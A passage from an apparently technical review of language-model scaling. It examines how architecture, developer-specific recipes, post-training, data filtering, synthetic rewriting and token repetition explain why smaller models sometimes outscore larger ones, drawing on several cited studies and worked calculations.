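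The sample of 92 models is also effectively smaller, because 28 of them belong to two families, Pythia and CodeGen. Only six have more than 50 billion parameters, and all six come from Meta or Alibaba, so the database provides little evidence about what separates families at that size. It contains no mixture-of-experts models, though many of the largest open-weight releases now use that architecture.

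Developers seldom release models that turned out badly, and nobody can correct for models that never appeared. The researchers did correct for a milder problem, which is that noisy estimates are more likely to look large and attract attention. They estimated the effect of each architectural choice on each test, holding parameters and tokens constant, and then used the relation between effect size and standard error to estimate the effect a perfectly precise test would show.

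After correcting for parameters and tokens, the differences associated with architecture are small. Rotary position embeddings, which mark word order, come with a gain of 1.5 points, and RMSNorm, a simple way of rescaling the numbers inside the network, with 2.3. The largest clear effect is 3.4 points for grouped-query attention, which lets attention heads share some of their values. Developers adopted it mainly to save memory, and there is little reason to expect it to raise accuracy. The gain more likely reflects newer recipes in the models that use it.

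### A second estimate, from 809 models

A larger study puts the question in terms of developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. They excluded reasoning models and fitted this regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log10(C) + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε

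Here y is the score after correction for guessing, and C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. δ is the progress that all developers share, ν is the developer's own advantage, and ε is the residual for the individual model.

Training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14%, and shared progress about 7%, averaged over the order in which the terms enter, as with Shapley values. The remaining 47% is unexplained variation between individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% and the unexplained share falls to 36%.

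Much of the variation left between individual models probably reflects post-training. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each fine-tuned version the token count of its base. Versions of the same base model therefore have the same compute but different scores, and the regression can attribute those differences only to the developer or to the leftover variation.

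A developer's advantage, ν, has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). With β = 0.789, Microsoft's ν of 1.407 is equivalent to about 60 times as much compute, relative to small developers. The equivalent is about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen, 5 for Meta and 2.3 for DeepSeek. These figures are rough. The standard error of β is 0.19, and moving β by that much in either direction, with ν unchanged, puts Microsoft anywhere between about 27 and 230 times. The advantage also includes any gain from preparing for multiple-choice tests.

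Google's Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, scored 16.6% after correction for guessing, while Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. The study estimates that, in log-odds, the smaller model lost 1.4 from its lower compute but gained 0.7 from progress shared across developers over time and 0.8 from Nvidia's own advantage.

However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger trained model and distilling that model's predictions into what was left. Minitron's compute figure corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, so it seems to leave out the larger model's training. Part of the advantage attributed to Nvidia's skill in the regression therefore comes from this uncounted compute.

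### Architecture under controlled conditions

The meta-analysis found small effects for architecture, but it compared only variants of one design. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared standard transformers with three families of linear models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using full attention. All 64 models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on text from Nemotron-CC.

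The differences between architectures nearly disappeared after careful tuning at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a typical size for university experiments. They became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Adding Canon layers, which mix information between neighboring tokens, let an 8-billion-parameter transformer reach the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens.

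Under the scaling law's 2024 constants, a saving of that size at a trillion tokens lowers loss by about 0.01, a modest gain that an 8-billion-parameter model could also get by growing about 20%. In the multilingual arithmetic study, by comparison, a family one standard deviation above average had an advantage equivalent to 2.6 times as many parameters. Architecture can determine which of two models with similar sizes and scores ranks higher, but it is unlikely to explain why a 7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one.

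### Post-training can outweigh size

Comparisons of base models leave out post-training by design, but most people use post-trained models. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured how much post-training matters in a small game. Four buttons each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The model presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and must then name the biased one. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time and perfect play 67.8%. Human players succeeded about 61% of the time.

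In separate regressions across 19 open models, training regime explained 86% of the variance in success rate, the choice between a dense and mixture-of-experts design 42%, and model size 9%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Regime and design together explained 90.6%, and adding size raised that only to 90.8%.

The regime categories reflect both how a model was trained and whether it could write out reasoning before answering. Guiomar and colleagues distinguished models trained for extended reasoning, models that wrote out some reasoning without being asked, and a group they labeled "base", whose members could answer with only one token. Many models in this last group are instruction-tuned, including Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so they are not base models in the usual sense. Keeping track of up to 15 colored results and comparing four buttons is hard without room to write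 out intermediate steps.

The same model does better when it can generate more tokens before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded in about 52% of games at low reasoning effort and 61% at high effort. The effect is large enough for a smaller model to beat a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning succeeded about 53% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters and one token per answer, succeeded about 37% of the time.

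This result applies more naturally to GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, than to HellaSwag or PIQA, where it doesn't carry over directly because log-likelihood scoring doesn't let a reasoning model reason first.

Parameter count predicts scores better when every model answers under similar conditions, as in the multilingual arithmetic study. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on whether they can track what a character in a story wrongly believes. Parameters, tokens and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variance, but only parameters had a significant effect, about 8 points of accuracy per tenfold increase. Instruction tuning may have had no significant effect because it is a much weaker treatment than training for long reasoning. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored highest, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter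 version.

### Why the shares disagree

Size explains 9% of the variance in one study and compute explains 32% in another. Both figures are correct because, as with the tests of stored facts, the share depends on the range of sizes a study includes. To illustrate the effect of range with invented numbers, suppose each tenfold increase in parameters adds 10 points to a score, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 4, and differences between corpora have a standard deviation of 5 points.

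| Sizes tested (invented) | Token budgets tested | Share due to size | Share due to tokens | Share due to corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 3B, 10B | 1T, 3T, 10T | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 1B, 10B, 100B | 1T, 3T, 10T | 71% | 3% | 27% |

The two rows differ only in the range of model sizes, yet the main cause appears to change from the corpus to size. The 809-model study shows the same pattern in real data. Among the highest-scoring models, whose compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. The developer matters far more among small models of similar compute, which is the comparison someone makes when choosing between two models that fit on the same laptop.

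Effects in points per doubling are therefore more useful than shares, and they require an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

An experiment to measure how much separates model families beyond parameters and tokens would train every model size on every corpus with every token budget. For example, models of 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, budgets of 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 trillion tokens, and five corpora would require 60 training runs. All runs would use the same architecture and tokenizer, and the researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each model size.

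Two projects come close to separating the effects of parameters, tokens and training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes of up to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. But every model got 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models also saw more tokens, and the results can't separate the two effects. The open-sci-ref runs vary sizes, token counts and corpora more freely but stop at 1.7 billion parameters, well below the sizes of the best-known rank reversals.

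Compute is the main obstacle. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the 60 runs would take about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly nine times the training compute of Llama 2 70B. The 27-billion-parameter models would use two thirds of that. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points in scores, so a single run per cell would leave small corpus effects in doubt. Repeating the 1- and 3-billion-parameter runs with two more seeds would add only a fifth to the total compute.

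Strictly filtered corpora create another difficulty, because a 4.5-trillion-token run would go through the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC about four times. A fair design would either accept the repetition as a consequence of strict filtering or loosen the filter as the token budget grows, and this choice determines whether the comparison tests a fixed filter or one adjusted to the budget.

The researchers would then give all 60 base models identical post-training and test them before and after it, on multiple-choice questions in both the cloze and lettered formats and on some held-out tests that nobody had used to choose a corpus. If models with the same size and token budget scored within a point or two of each other whatever their training corpus, token budgets would account for most of the reversals between base models. If scores still differed widely between corpora on the held-out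 tests, filtering would be the better explanation. A gap that appeared only in the lettered format, or that closed after identical post-training, would suggest preparation for the tests.

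## Whether better data keep their advantage as models grow

Most controlled comparisons of corpora used models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on at most a few trillion tokens. Some open-weight developers now train much larger models on 15 to 36 trillion tokens. A corpus that leads in the small comparisons may or may not lead at that scale, depending on which part of the scaling law better data change.

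### If better data act like more tokens

The simplest assumption is that curation multiplies the token budget. If one token of a better corpus teaches a model as much as q tokens of an ordinary one, then D tokens of the better corpus count as qD effective tokens, and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Subtracting this from the loss on the ordinary corpus gives the better corpus's lead:

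lead = (1 − q^−β) · B/D^β

The first factor is constant and the second shrinks as D grows, so the lead fades with more training tokens. The table uses the refitted 2024 constants and assumes q = 4. The last column shows how much larger a 7-billion-parameter model would have to be to gain as much from size alone.

| Tokens, same for both corpora | Lead in loss | Equivalent increase in parameters |
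|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.079 | 5.1 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.8 times |
| 10 trillion | 0.015 | 1.3 times |

At 100 billion tokens, the better corpus would let a 7B model match a 36B model trained on ordinary text, but at 10 trillion tokens the 7B model could match only a 9B model.

The advantage of better data lasts longer if a developer increases parameters and tokens together. At 20 tokens per parameter, using the same corpus has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by 4.0 for a 7B model and by 3.7 for a 70B one. The two figures are close because α and β are nearly equal. The advantage fades mainly when a developer trains a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

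Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put quality into the formula explicitly:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

Q is the data quality, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. In their experiments it was the share of training samples left uncorrupted. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the samples. According to their fit, corrupting half the samples raises the loss by 0.31 at 100 million tokens but by only 0.05 at 10 billion. The penalty followed the same curve at all three data sizes, as the effective-token assumption predicts.

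The fitted γ was about 0.40 and should be compared with β, also about 0.40, because the formula treats D tokens of quality Q as D · Q^(γ/β) clean ones. Corrupting half the samples therefore did about as much harm as removing half the tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues instead read a γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate corruption well. In a second experiment, on translation, γ/β was about 0.7, so those models tolerated corruption somewhat better.

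Each task used only one model size, so the study can't show whether data quality matters more or less for larger models. Random tokens are also a cruder defect than any difference between two filtered web corpora.

### If better data change the exponents

Better data could also change how fast loss falls. As evidence, *ScalingFilter* (2024) cites experiments by Bi and colleagues in which better data increased the share of extra compute worth spending on model size. A fixed token multiplier wouldn't change that share, because it doesn't change the exponents α and β.

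If two corpora have different values of B and β, their data terms are equal at

D* = (B_Y / B_X)^(1/(β_Y − β_X))

If the corpus with the larger exponent also has the smaller coefficient, it leads at any realistic budget, and the ratio between the two data terms keeps growing. If it has the larger coefficient, the curves cross. In an invented example, the data term is 100/D^0.22 for corpus X and 400/D^0.27 for corpus Y, and both have the same E and size term.

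| Tokens | Corpus X (invented) | Corpus Y (invented) | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 0.380 | 0.429 | X, by 0.048 |
| 1.1 trillion | 0.224 | 0.224 | equal |
| 10 trillion | 0.138 | 0.124 | Y, by 0.014 |

A developer who compared the two at 100 billion tokens would choose X, but Y is better at 10 trillion. Y's lead peaks at about 0.017 near 66 trillion tokens and then shrinks, because both terms approach zero. The gap would be permanent only if the two differed in E.

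The crossing point is also very sensitive to the exponents. Here it is 4^20, or 1.1 trillion tokens, because the exponents differ by 0.05. If they differed by 0.06, it would be about 11 billion tokens, and if they differed by 0.04, about 1,100 trillion. A useful prediction of the crossing would require estimating both exponents to better than 0.01.

### The QualityPajama experiments

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether curation changes the exponents. The group, based mainly at Meta, built a collection of 23 corpora from Common Crawl called QualityPajama. They made 14 by filtering and deduplication, and nine by having a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite pages. They trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters, measured their loss on held-out web pages and other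 English text, and fitted the five constants for each corpus. Runs on the filtered corpora stopped at 40 billion tokens, while runs on the rewritten ones went to 200 billion with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

All five constants varied between corpora, and stricter filtering did not move them steadily in one direction. As the researchers added filters in sequence, α rose when they removed adult content, fell when they removed garbled pages, fell again when they kept only pages with many important links, and rose when they removed duplicates. Filtered corpora with larger exponents also tended to have larger coefficients, with rank correlations of 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. This combination makes curves cross, and the fitted curves often did.

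The best corpus also depended on which resource was held fixed. Adding tokens helps more with a corpus that has a large β, while adding parameters helps more with one that has a large α. At roughly the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of parameters differed between corpora by a factor of up to 14, and the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of up to 182.

Some of this variation must come from the fitting. Over a limited range of sizes, a steeper exponent with a larger coefficient gives almost the same curve as a flatter one with a smaller coefficient, so errors in the two are correlated. The standard fit also put E near zero for 59% of the pairs of training corpus and test text, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. Ardalani and colleagues added a penalty that kept E near a theoretical estimate, which cut such cases to 3.3%. The differences between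 filters remained, so they concluded that the shifts are real.

Their estimates of compute savings are harder to accept. Removing exact duplicates cut the text by 17% but, according to the fits, reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well raised the factor to 300. For an 8B model trained on 40 billion tokens, the published constants give a loss of about 7.7 before deduplication and 4.6 after removing exact duplicates. At a loss of 7.7, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.05%, far worse than a trained model of that size should manage. Deduplication probably helps, but the constants are too implausible to show by how much.

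The constants for the synthetic corpora look more typical, and the loss curves they imply cross. The table shows the implied losses for mixtures of ordinary web text and pages rewritten as questions and answers. The right-hand column uses the size and token budget of Llama 3.1 405B, both far larger than those of any model in the study.

| Share rewritten | 3B parameters, 200B tokens | 405B parameters, 15.6T tokens |
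|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| 33% | 2.79 | 1.66 |
| 67% | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.75 | 1.71 |

The best mixture beats both pure corpora at both scales, but its synthetic share falls from two thirds for the smaller model to one third for the larger one. This change depends mostly on the estimates of E, which are 1.41 for the one-third share and 1.53 for the two-thirds share. The evidence that mixing helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for which proportion is best for a large model.

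### Why other studies found a stable ranking

Nezhurina and colleagues, by contrast, found that corpora ranked in much the same order for models from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, and that the gaps between corpora widened as the models grew. The two results are compatible for several reasons.

Nezhurina and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, and Ardalani and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text. A corpus can improve one without the other, as the mixed results for FineWeb-Edu showed. The ranking of the QualityPajama filters also depended on the test text. Rankings of the filtered corpora by any one fitted constant had an average correlation of only 0.32 to 0.46 between different kinds of text.

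The corpora in the stable ranking also differ much more from one another, ranging from lightly filtered collections to Nemotron-CC-HQ. Many of the QualityPajama corpora differ by a single mild filter, so small changes in their curves can reverse their order.

The results also depend on the range of scale studied. Nezhurina and colleagues compared all their corpora over a 13-fold range of sizes and at no more than 300 billion tokens. Ardalani and colleagues extrapolated their curves far beyond their largest runs, and many crossings appear only there. But MixtureVitae's rise in the ranking shows that curves can cross even within the smaller range.

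### When the clean text runs out

Both versions of the formula assume that the developer has enough text, but strict filters can leave too little for a large token budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) called the choice between repeating good text and accepting worse pages the quality-quantity tradeoff. With compute for six passes over one pool of data, a developer could train on the best pool six times or on the three best pools twice each. The best pool loses value quickly with repetition, so the right choice depends on the compute budget.

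How much a repeated token is worth depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. They compared each run with one that used the same number of fresh tokens, and found that repetition raised the loss by about

0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

A second pass over the training text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

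With U fixed, z grows in proportion to model size. In separate runs on one billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew along with the model, the best number of passes over the web text stayed near four.

These results also show a weakness in the effective-token formula. The formula counts a repeated token as a non-negative fraction of a fresh one, so repetition should never leave a model worse off than a single pass. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did end up worse.

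Their formula gives a rough idea of what strict filtering costs a large model. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion clean tokens and goes through them 15 times. At about four bytes per token, the penalty compared with 15 trillion fresh tokens of the same quality would be:

| Model | z | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 70B | 1.0 | 0.055 |
| 700B | 9.8 | 0.65 |

A corpus with q = 4 would have a lead of about 0.013 at this budget if its text never ran out. The 7B model would keep more than half of that lead, but the 70B model would lose all of it and do better on fresh, loosely filtered text. These estimates extrapolate far from models below 400 million parameters, but they suggest that strict filtering favors small models. Strict filtering could therefore contribute to reversals, although the developer of a larger model can loosen the filter.

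Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training and discourages memorization. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70%. That would lower the 70B figure to about 0.017, close to break-even.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared repeated passes over a strictly filtered corpus, DCLM, with a single pass over a loosely filtered one. The loose corpus was a version of RefinedWeb that contains DCLM and is ten times larger. They trained models of up to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 252 billion tokens. At the largest scale, a model trained on ten passes over a small sample of DCLM scored 48.9 on the 22-test core average, compared with 55.0 for a model trained on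 a single pass over ten times as much DCLM. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3, enough to beat a single pass over RefinedWeb. The strict filter therefore kept its advantage through ten passes, though repetition reduced it. Fang and colleagues expect the looser corpus to give better results if text becomes much scarcer than compute.

Developers can also repeat only the best pages. In *InfoLaw*, a ByteDance study, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted a web corpus into six quality bands and modeled how much a network learns from each band as repetition increases. Fitted to 27 runs with at most 1.2 billion parameters, their model predicted the results of runs up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same runs overestimated how well larger models would do when trained on repeated clean text.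 For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the best mixture took half its tokens from the top 5% of pages and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, so the top pages were repeated about ten times.

Repetition also helped in German. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that models with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes over a 28-billion-token selection of dense text than after a single pass over varied text.

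### Whether filtering eventually stops paying

With enough compute, unfiltered data may work better than filtered data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for many passes, separately on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions that kept 2% to 50% of the text. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss.

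When the researchers added web pages with each page's words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually predicted normal text better than it did without them. Their explanation is that a large network can handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small network the two compete for the same parameters.

Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when there is more of it to train on. For a 1B model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For the whole 240-trillion-token crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that this would happen near 10^30 operations, and they put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26.

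This result conflicts less with Fang and colleagues' than it appears to, because Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest loss however much compute it took, while Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens and compared benchmark scores. The small samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and the projection covers only RefinedWeb's fairly mild filter. Even so, the projected crossing, where unfiltered text becomes the better choice, is far beyond the training compute of any open-weight model. GLM-5 used about 7 × 10^24 operations, counting only its active parameters, and would have needed more than 100,000 times as much compute to reach that point.
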